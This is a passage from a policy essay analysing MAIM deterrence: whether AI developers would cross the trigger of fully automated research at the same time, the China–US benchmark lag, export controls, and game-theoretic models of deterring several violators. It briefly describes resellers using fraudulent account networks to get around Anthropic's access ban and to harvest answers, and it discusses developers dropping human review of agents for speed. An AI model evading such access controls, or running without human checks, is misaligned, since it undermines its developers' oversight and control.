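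Vendors can also refuse particular customers. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12, and would not give Cursor future models such as Astra. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them before. But developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

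The terms that OpenAI wants to enforce bear on the first premise. Reuters reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. A rival that set a purchased agent to work on its own next model could well breach its contract. The market in agents is therefore less open to AI developers than to other buyers, at least on paper. xAI's admission suggests that these terms may not stop a determined rival.

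Chinese developers also face a ban by country, since Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get around this with large networks of fraudulent accounts, replacing each one that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says its newer countermeasures have cut the harvesting of Claude's answers by 90–99%, Realtid reports, but it doesn't necessarily expect the effect to last. A network of throwaway accounts is also poorly suited to a research program whose agents must run day and night on confidential code.

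Chips are harder to fake than accounts. License conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports this estimate and former OpenAI researcher Will DePue's claim that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China.

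In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to curb remote rental of AI chips, according to CBS News' *Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026). Data centers anywhere in the world now need licensed chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported. The same rule rescinded the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which had added export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, though the government had never enforced those controls.

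### Why equal tools need not give equal speed

Even if none of these barriers worked and every developer had the same agents on the same day, developers could still automate at different speeds.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days when people do all the work. Amdahl's law again limits the speed-up, but agents now need some time for their share. If agents do a share p of the work ten times faster than people, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/10).

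| Share of work done by agents (p) | Days for the agents | Days for people | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 times |

Suppose two developers subscribe to the same agent. One has tidy code and years of experiment records, so it can hand over 95% of the work, while the other can hand over only 80%. After a year, the better-prepared developer has made about 83 months of progress at the old pace and the other about 43, a gap of 40 months despite using the same tool.

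The example assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the agents' work is as good as people's and needs no checking, and that the list of tasks stays the same. If people and agents could work at the same time, both developers would be faster, but checking the agents' work would slow them down. The fixed list is the most doubtful assumption. Some participants in the CSET workshop pictured an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so p never reaches 100%. Others expected faster progress to remove each remaining bottleneck quickly, in which case the slower developer might be stuck at 80% for only a few weeks and the 40 months would shrink to very little.

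Computing power produces a similar difference. Suppose that 20 of the 100 days are spent waiting for experiments to run, and that a second developer has half as many chips and so waits 40 days. Before automation, its project takes 120 days, and it works at 83% of its rival's pace. Both then give the other 80 days of work to the same agents, which finish it in eight. The projects now take 28 and 48 days, so the same shortage of chips holds the second developer to 58% of its rival's pace. This assumes that the agents can't get by with smaller experiments, though Davidson fears they might.

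MAIM's trigger requires full automation, so a speedup alone does not meet it. Going from 95% to 100% automation makes research less than one and a half times as fast, but a developer crosses the trigger only when AI takes over the last of its tasks, however early it automated the rest. Suppose two companies buy the same agents at the same time, and by January the agents can do 95% of the work at each. One company trains a model on its own research records and automates the remainder by March. The other has fewer records and needs until the following February, so it crosses 11 months later.

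The remaining work is likely to be the work that depends most on the company. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on automation inside the laboratories, models are weakest at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. It also describes dividing scarce computing power between projects as a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics, which is much harder to automate than coding. An agent newly bought from a vendor has no information about which of a company's failed experiments deserve a second try, or which team has exaggerated its results. Leading companies are also well placed to teach a model such things, because their staff produce the examples of frontier research it would learn from.

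But the last 5% might need no inside knowledge. A sufficiently capable model might read a company's code and logs, work out the rest and choose good experiments anywhere. If a vendor sold that model to everyone, each buyer with enough chips could cross the trigger within weeks of its release. This is easier to believe if, as Clark thinks, most progress in AI comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with little need for radical new ideas. Toner and colleagues doubt that the evidence will settle such disagreements in advance, since each side can explain away whatever contradicts its view.

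### Which kind of automation the market spreads

On this evidence, the market spreads AI-assisted research very well. Engineering is the part of the work that agents do best and that varies least between companies, and vendors make money by selling agents to anyone who writes software. Where vendors refuse to sell, would-be buyers can use distilled or open-weight models, which are somewhat weaker.

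Full automation may not spread in the same way. It requires a model that its developer has a reason to keep to itself, chips that governments ration, and records that companies guard. OpenAI's treatment of Cursor also shows that a vendor can choose its customers, so it could sell a research-capable agent to banks and hospitals but withhold it from other AI developers.

Parallel research or theft could still lead several developers to cross at about the same time. A critic who expects simultaneous crossings of MAIM's own trigger has to rely on one of these, or explain why the first company to automate its research would sell the means to its competitors.

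## Estimating how far apart the crossings would be

The objection's second premise is that developers would cross the trigger within a short time of one another. Two crossings are effectively simultaneous for a deterrer if the gap between them is shorter than its response delay.

### Five crossings and three response delays

Suppose State A's three developers cross the trigger at months 0, 2 and 3, and State B's two developers cross it at months 5 and 9. The response delay starts at month 0.

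| Response delay | Developers past the trigger when the deterrer can act | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | State A |
| 4 months | 3 | State A |
| 6 months | 4 | Three in State A, one in State B |

With a four-month delay, the deterrer can no longer single out a company, but it can still single out a country. With a six-month delay, it can't single out either.

These counts assume that the deterrer knows the dates. Suppose its estimate of each date has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two months. The error in the difference between two dates then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 months. The crossings at months 0 and 2 are 0.71 of a standard deviation apart, so the deterrer gets their order wrong about 24% of the time. If better intelligence cut the standard deviation for each date to one month, the deterrer would get the order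 wrong about 8% of the time. The order of the two states is easier to get right than the order of State A's companies. Even with a two-month standard deviation, the deterrer would place State B's first crossing before State A's only about 4% of the time.

Real errors may not be independent. An intelligence service that noticed every crossing three months late would still get the order right. But a service that watches foreign laboratories less closely than domestic ones would tend to date foreign crossings too late, and would think its own country is further ahead than it is.

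### What released models show

No developer appears to have crossed MAIM's trigger yet, so nobody can measure the gaps between crossings. The best substitute is the time one developer takes to match another's released models.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading American companies are weeks apart on this index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 outscored Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later. Google retook the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed it 14 days later with GPT-5.4 Pro. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had retaken the lead from Google in 16 days, according to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.6 points lower. Meta was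 further behind. Its Muse Spark scored about the same in April 2026 as Opus 4.6 had two months earlier.

These intervals partly reflect release schedules. A company whose next model is a week from release appears to be behind, even if it already uses that model internally. The margins are also small, often a point or less, while Epoch's uncertainty ranges for single models are around ten points wide. Still, if crossings were spaced like these releases, a deterrer would have only weeks to act before a second American company passed the trigger.

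Chinese developers are months behind. Epoch's May 2026 study compares open-weight models with closed ones, but it is a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The gap between those dates averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to October 2025.

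This test is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it outscores the older model in at least 5% of Epoch's statistical resamplings. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The difference in scores suggests a similar lag. It averaged 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the rate the best score has risen since September 2024 (about 14 points a year).

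CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then looks for the earlier American model with the closest ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked comparable to models that were only two months old.

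CAISI's private tests explain much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across more benchmarks and concluded that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. With that correction, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests often use third-party hosting services for open-weight models, and poor hosting could lower those models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

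The newer GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, came closer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on the short tasks but only a model nearly seven months old on the networks. The longer lag may be more relevant, because attacking a network requires a model to plan and keep going over many steps, as automated research would. But the evidence for it is weaker, because there were fewer networks than short tasks. AISI had measured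 lags of six to ten months for models from 2025.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
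| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags come from models that have already been matched. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but that doesn't show when a Chinese model will match one from April, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

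Other results make the lag look much smaller. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, though Epoch later put the same model six to seven months behind on its broader cybersecurity index. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who put top Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. That 3% is the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. Small gaps can also mean little when strong models score about the same, as on GPQA-Diamond, where they all score about 90% and may differ by only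 a point.

Six to eight months is therefore a better estimate of China's lag in general ability than Epoch's headline figure of four. It is close to the six months that Wildeford and Delaney gave for 2022–2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a forecast that the lag may grow to nine months because of export controls and measures against distillation.

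### Why crossings may be spaced differently

Developers cross the trigger with their internal models, which they may use for months before release. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

The gap between release dates matches the gap between when two models were ready only if both companies wait equally long before release. Suppose an American company uses a new model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company uses its own for one. If the Chinese release comes six months after the American one, the Chinese model was ready eight months after the American one, because the American company waited two months longer.

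American companies have recently had more reasons to delay releasing models, as the restrictions on Fable 5 and the staged release of Astra showed. Axios noted in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead. The lag between American and Chinese releases could therefore shrink even if the lag between the laboratories themselves stayed the same. A deterrer that relied on release dates would then underestimate the time between crossings.

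Outside testers could also overestimate a Chinese developer's lag, because the developer could keep its best model secret. A rival government might then learn of the mistake only after the developer had crossed the trigger.

Full automation takes chips, research records and a decision to stop directing the work, as well as capable models, so even a perfect measure of each developer's internal models would not give the crossing dates. A developer whose models are eight months behind the leader's could cross two months after the leader or two years after. The measured lag is a starting point, but the uncertainty around it is probably larger than the lag itself.

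### How a short time gap can hide a large capability gap

Two developers can be close together in time and far apart in ability. The capability gap here is in months of progress at the pace before automation. Suppose one developer crosses L months before another, and that crossing makes its research s times as fast. At that moment it is L months ahead. Each month afterward, it makes s months' worth of ordinary progress and its rival makes one, so its lead grows by s − 1. This stops after L months, when the rival crosses and speeds up too. At month t the lead is therefore

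L + (s − 1) × min(t, L),

where min(t, L) is the smaller of the two numbers. If the developers are five months apart, the lead grows as follows.

| Months since the leader crossed | Lead if research is 2 times as fast | Lead if research is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 23 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 50 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 50 months |

The final lead is s × L. In calendar time, the follower still reaches every level of ability five months after the leader. But if research is ten times as fast, the leader has models that would have taken the follower more than four years to build at the ordinary pace. Even two American companies that crossed two weeks apart would end up five months apart in ability, not much less than the lag between the United States and China today.

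The formula leaves out what the developers learn from each other. Ideas leak through published papers, departing staff and released products, and even modest leaks can shrink both the time gap and the capability gap. Suppose the follower picks up a tenth of the leader's extra progress as it happens, and crosses once it reaches the level at which the leader crossed. At a tenfold speed-up, the follower then crosses after about 2.6 months instead of five, and the leader is about 26 months ahead instead of 50. If half of the extra progress leaks, the follower crosses in less than a month and the lead is only about nine months. But a company in the middle of an automated research program would have strong reasons to publish less, so leaks may be smallest during the period when they would narrow the gaps most.

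Theft could close the gap suddenly. If the follower stole the leader's best model at month 3 and had the chips to run it, it could erase a 32-month lead. It would then cross at month 3 instead of month 5, leaving a deterrer less time to act against the leader alone.

Limits on computing power narrow the gap in ability by reducing s. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) multiplies two trends to measure effective compute. The computing power available to AI laboratories doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective compute every 3.7 months. Suppose automation makes algorithms improve ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the construction of chip factories and datacenters. Effective compute would then grow about five times as fast, not ten, and a five-month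 gap between crossings would produce a gap in ability equal to 26 months of progress at the earlier rate, rather than 50.

A chip shortage can also widen the gap if it is worse for the follower. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the follower's only six times as fast, then after both have crossed, the lead keeps growing each month by four months of research at the original speed. Export controls on China could have this effect.

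The assumption that s stays constant may also be wrong. In Lermen's simple model, AI research ability improves at a rate proportional to that ability, so research keeps getting faster. Suppose the leader's research is still at the ordinary pace when it crosses, but its speed then doubles every five months. The follower crosses five months later and speeds up in the same way. Measured in months of research at the ordinary pace, the leader is about seven months ahead when the follower crosses, 14 months ahead five months later, and 29 months ahead five months after that. The gap keeps widening even though both developers have automated their research and the leader's only advantage is its earlier start.

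### Whether a lead of months would matter

These calculations are relevant to the dispute over whether a lead of months could let one state dominate. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if AI doesn't improve in a sudden jump, perhaps no country will ever get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could cause such a jump, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

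A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay states the proponents' position more precisely, arguing that a state's security depends on the gap in AI capabilities between nations, not on how capable any one nation's AI is. If the United States and China could be highly confident of staying close, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. But if automated research sped up development, "a small time gap" could become a large gap in capability. The commenter adds that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a kind of sabotage under MAIM, because it narrows this gap.

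The two sides mostly disagree about s. Suppose, as an invented threshold, that a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress would be decisive. If the United States crossed six months before China, it would gain that lead only if automation made research at least ten times as fast. A company that crossed two weeks before a rival would need research to be at least 120 times as fast. Altman mentioned the same two speeds when he imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. At the lower speed, a six-month lead could decide the contest between states, but a two-week lead between companies would be too short to be decisive.

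Nobody has measured s for fully automated research. Estimates of how long a recursion would take to reach superintelligence are disputed and run from days to years. Calculating s from them also requires an estimate of how much progress separates today's models from superintelligence. If that progress would take ten years at the ordinary pace, making it in six months would mean going 20 times as fast, and making it in two weeks about 260 times as fast.

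Lermen expects exponential progress but gives no multiplier. He acknowledges that his model holds only if automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data and hardware, and the possibility that new ideas become harder to find. He cites a 2025 paper by Thorstad as an example of the view that such obstacles could prevent an explosion. He also cites Davidson and colleagues, who explore how progress could keep accelerating, for instance if AI also automated hardware research.

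Amdahl's law implies that the first of these bottlenecks limits the lead. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a typical project, s can't exceed 5 unless the agents get by with smaller experiments, and a six-month time gap would produce a lead of at most 30 months.

Human review is another limit, but developers can choose to remove it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) every day. That is about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read, so having people check everything would give up most of the speed. A developer that stopped checking would go faster and come closer to meeting MAIM's definition of full automation, so the same decision could cause both the speed-up and the crossing.

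Diminishing returns could make the leader's advantage temporary. Suppose automated research goes ten times as fast, but useful ideas run out after two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. A developer that crossed five months before its rival would reach this ceiling in 2.4 months, with a lead of about 27 months' worth of progress. The rival would then catch up, crossing at month 5 and reaching the same ceiling at about month 7.4. The large capability gap would last only a few months, and whether that was long enough to dominate anybody would depend on how quickly the leader could turn better models into weapons.

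Governments will have to act on their own view of these gaps, which may differ from the measurements. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. She notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She attributes this to anxiety and to a habit of mistaking China's ambitions for achievements. A government that thought this way might treat a Chinese crossing as imminent when it was still eight months away. A government that trusted the benchmarks completely might underestimate how close a developer was to crossing if its best model had never been released.

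## Deciding whom to deter when several have crossed

A deterrer that finds several developers past the trigger would threaten their governments, even though any sabotage would target individual projects. If China wanted an American laboratory to stop, it would direct its threat at the US government, which can give the laboratory orders and has far more to lose. If three American companies had crossed, China would have three projects to sabotage but only one government to threaten. In the earlier example of five developers, a deterrer with a four-month response delay would find three past the trigger, all in State A, so it would have only State A's government to threaten. The objection's fourth premise, that a trigger does not identify a target once several have crossed it, is false in a case like this.

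### The state as the unit

Threatening a government makes sense only if that government can hold its companies back. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could get a model taken off the market, but ordering a company to stop using one internally would be a bigger step and much harder to check. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organization, describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most important tasks) if a private laboratory had built it. A threat to Washington would then be weaker, because Washington might be unable to comply, but Beijing might also feel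 less need to make one.

The political science article *Contra Schelling* makes a broader version of this complaint. Thomas Schelling was an economist whose work in the 1960s shaped modern deterrence theory. The article argues that his assumptions about coercion fit badly in a world of many autonomous, interconnected actors. Leading AI companies, with their foreign staff, customers and suppliers, are a fair example of such actors.

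Deterring the state instead of individual companies also changes the kind of deterrence. If the deterrer disables one of three American projects, the other two continue. To hold Washington responsible for all three, the deterrer has to threaten something that Washington as a whole values, which moves it from denial toward punishment and up MAIM's ladder of escalation. Washington then has to deter several developers, but it can use courts, licenses and inspectors, which no foreign government could use on an American datacenter.

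### When rivals, allies and the deterrer's own companies have crossed

The automation trigger is least useful for deciding whom to deter once both main rivals have crossed it, because what matters then is how far apart they are. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. If one rival later began to pull away, the other would again have a target to deter, but it would have to identify that target by measuring the gap, since both would already have crossed the trigger.

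A deterrer whose own companies have crossed the trigger gives its rival less reason to comply. Suppose Washington tells Beijing to stop automated research while American companies continue. If Beijing complies, it avoids sabotage but falls further behind, which is the outcome it already feared. To make compliance acceptable, Washington would have to restrain its own companies too, or promise not to exploit their lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly make such a promise.

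If an ally crosses the trigger, the deterrer may have good reason to object, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it is unlikely to use force. The United States would hardly sabotage a British datacenter when it could withhold chips or complain in private. China would notice the exemption and could reasonably conclude that the trigger applied only to America's rivals.

If a British project crossed the trigger, Beijing would gain less by sabotaging the American ones, because the British project could continue after they had stopped. Mueller lists redundancy among allies as one way to make a country's AI sector resilient. He also suggests that a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain it.

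A third state with weak AI faces all of these developers together. Russia is behind both American and Chinese companies, so it hardly matters to Moscow which crossed first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models. But James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, so a nuclear state could still resist coercion on anything vital to it. If Russian leaders believed this, they could tolerate others crossing. Mueller warns, however, that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do. A weak state without nuclear weapons would have less protection than Russia and fewer ways to make a credible threat.

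### A threat has to offer a way out

Besides identifying a target, a coercer must let it avoid the penalty by complying. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studies nuclear coercion, explained this to Harvard's Belfer Center with an example from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Anyone who says "Stop or I'll shoot" also implies that they won't shoot if the other person stops. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) applies the same requirement to deterrence and to compellence, which means forcing someone to change what they are already doing. According to the paper, whether a target believes it will be spared if it complies depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint.

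Assuring developers that they won't be punished if they comply matters as much as threatening to punish them if they cross. Suppose crossing is worth 6 to a developer and being punished is worth −10, in arbitrary units. Let q be the chance that the deterrer punishes the developer if it crosses, and f the chance that the deterrer punishes it if it complies. Crossing then yields 6 − 10q on average and complying yields −10f, so the threat works only if q − f is greater than 0.6. A deterrer that punishes 90% of offenders and 10% of compliant developers meets this condition, with a difference of 0.8. If it punishes 40% of compliant developers, the difference falls to 0.5 and a developer does better by crossing, even though offenders are as likely to be punished as before.

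Pauly calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book, explains that whatever coercers do to make their threats more credible and severe also undermines their assurance that they won't punish a target that complies. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program to show how assurance can help coercion succeed. The dilemma would be acute under MAIM. A state that has secretly prepared to disable a rival's datacenters can carry out its threat more easily, but the rival may conclude that the attack will come eventually, even if it complies.

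Under MAIM's own wording, a developer that gets close to the trigger by using ordinary commercial tools can still comply by keeping people in charge of its research, however good the agents it has bought. Doing so would slow it down somewhat. If the trigger were set at a share of AI-written code, complying would mean giving up tools that every competitor uses, and few companies could do that and stay competitive. Some might even cross because a vendor updated its tools, without anyone having decided to cross, so a threat could not have deterred them.

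A developer that has already crossed the trigger needs to be able to avoid sabotage by restoring human direction. If it expects sabotage either way, it has no reason to go back and some reason to hurry. It also has to show that it has complied. If a deterrer suspects that the developer's staff merely approve whatever the agents propose, it might punish the developer anyway, which raises f.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a sharper objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on MAIM. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose program a rival has sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by continuing. In the example, suppose sabotage takes away only the 6 that crossing was worth, plus 1 spent on the attempt. The deterrer then has to succeed more than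 86% of the time to make crossing unattractive, compared with 60% when the penalty was 10.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under MAIM, states would direct their threats at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and so steer other states toward safer ones. This is a good answer, because a state that stopped short of a recursion would keep its AI-assisted research, whereas one that crossed could lose both the recursion and the research. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. But the answer works only if the deterring state leaves AI-assisted research alone, even when that research is making a rival stronger.

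### How several violators dilute one threat

*The dynamics of deterrence*, a 2009 paper by Kleiman and Kilmer, examines what happens when an authority can punish only a few of the people who break a rule. It shows that if potential offenders respond to threats, a higher chance of punishment can lead to less punishment overall. The higher chance can tip a group from one stable pattern, in which many people break the rule, to another in which few do. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Mark Kleiman illustrates this with a classroom where the same children and teacher could settle into either pattern. When one child throws a spitball, the teacher can deal with him. When many are misbehaving, she is too busy breaking up a fight to notice a spitball, and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything.

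Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and the deterrer can punish only one of them. A developer again gains 6 by crossing and loses 10 if punished. If both cross, the deterrer picks one at random to punish, so each expects to lose 5 from punishment, for a net gain of 1.

| | B crosses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A crosses** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −4, B gets 0 |
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

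It is stable for both developers to cross, because either would go from 1 to 0 by backing out alone. It is also stable for neither to cross, because a developer that crossed alone would lose 4. But if A can move first and B can see it, A will cross, knowing that B will then do better by crossing too. Kleiman reaches the same result with different numbers, in a game where obeying the rule costs $10 and the penalty is $15.

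The threat gets weaker with every developer that joins.

| Developers that cross | Chance of punishment for each | Expected result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 |

For all five to expect to lose by crossing, the deterrer would have to be able to punish four of them. If it could punish only three, each would expect to break even.

Kleiman proposes announcing the order of punishment. Suppose the deterrer says that if both developers cross, it will punish A. A then loses 4 by crossing, whatever B does, so A holds back. B would then be the only offender and would be punished, so B holds back too. The threat of a single punishment stops both developers, and the deterrer never has to carry it out. In principle this works for any number of developers, since nobody wants to be the first offender in the order. Kleiman says that a probation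 program called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point show that real enforcement can follow this principle.

A deterrer that can stop only one of five projects may still deter all five by naming its targets in order. This is the best reply to the objection's fifth premise, that a threat without a target does not deter.

But a deterrer that can punish only once may not want to use its punishment. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models a protest that people get chances to join one at a time, at random moments, while an authority gets its own random chances to punish. If the authority is slow, many people have joined before it can act, so each runs little risk and everyone joins. A fast authority usually catches the first person alone, but it may prefer to save its punishment for later.

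In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, suppose a fast deterrer picks at random among offenders. If it spared the first developer to cross, the second would face an expected loss of 5 and cross anyway. The deterrer gains nothing by waiting, so it punishes the first developer immediately, and the first developer, expecting this, never crosses. If the penalty is 15 instead, the second developer would face an expected loss of 7.5 and stay back, as would everyone after it. The deterrer can then deter all of them by keeping its punishment in reserve, so the first developer may be able to cross safely. The harsher penalty makes the threat against the first developer less credible, which Jehiel and Leduc compare to threatening a nuclear strike over a small offense.

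A deterrer can avoid this problem if it can tell developers apart and commit to punishing the first offender. In the model, it then needs only one punishment and doesn't have to be faster than the offenders, as long as they care enough about a later penalty. That would weaken the objection's third premise as well, because a response that came after several had crossed could still deter the first. In AI, though, a late response may not be possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack.

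Some states or companies may ignore threats altogether. A deterrer committed to punishing them would use up its capacity on them, leaving everyone else free to cross. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that the deterrer needs more punishments than there are fearless offenders, unless it can recognize the fearless and leave them alone. Leaving them alone might suit a government dealing with protesters, but it would be a poor policy here because a project that nothing can deter may be the one most worth stopping.

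### Why states are harder to deter than Kleiman's offenders

Unlike Kleiman's offenders, a state can retaliate against whoever punishes it. If the deterrer would lose 4 from retaliation and 10 from a lone automated project, sabotage is worthwhile. If a second rival project would cause the same loss of 10 anyway, sabotaging the first gains the deterrer nothing, and it still loses 4 from retaliation. Simultaneous crossings therefore reduce both the deterrer's reasons to carry out its threat and each developer's chance of being the target.

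Retaliation in kind may not discourage a state from carrying out its threat if that state is behind in the race. Mueller notes that such a state might accept an exchange in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen". A lagging state's threats against the leaders are therefore more credible than the leaders' threats against it.

Unlike a teacher who gives a pupil detention, a state that deters its rivals also competes with them, so Washington gains when a Chinese project stops. If Washington put a Chinese company at the top of its list, Beijing would suspect that the list was about market share, and might expect sabotage whether or not the company complied. The ranking works in theory because everyone believes it, so that suspicion could make it fail in practice.

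States also care about falling behind one another, which Kleiman's game leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival races. Suppose a developer loses 5 by falling behind, and punishment hurts a developer without stopping its project. If A expects B to cross, A would rather cross and lose 4 than hold back and lose 5, even though it is first on the list and certain to be punished. The deterrer then uses its only punishment on A and B crosses unpunished, so it is again stable for both to cross, despite the announced order. The order works better if sabotage stops projects, because then A can hold back without being left behind.

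Finally, the deterrer may not know who crossed first. A promise to punish the first to cross therefore depends on dating the crossings accurately. Under the earlier assumptions about dating errors, a developer that crosses two months before the next one faces a 76% chance of punishment, which is enough to deter it. If the crossings are less than about three weeks apart, that chance falls below 60% and crossing first becomes worthwhile. A list of names is more robust, because the deterrer needs to know only whether the developer at the top has crossed, not when.

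Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk. In a later model of protest, Jehiel and Leduc (2026) find that a government has reason to delay repression as long as the threat of it still dissuades people. When people can't see how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep the protest's size hidden. The protest can then grow until its size protects the participants and deterrence collapses. A deterrer that kept quiet about the crossings it had detected might make the same mistake.

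### RAND's doubts and the reply about attribution

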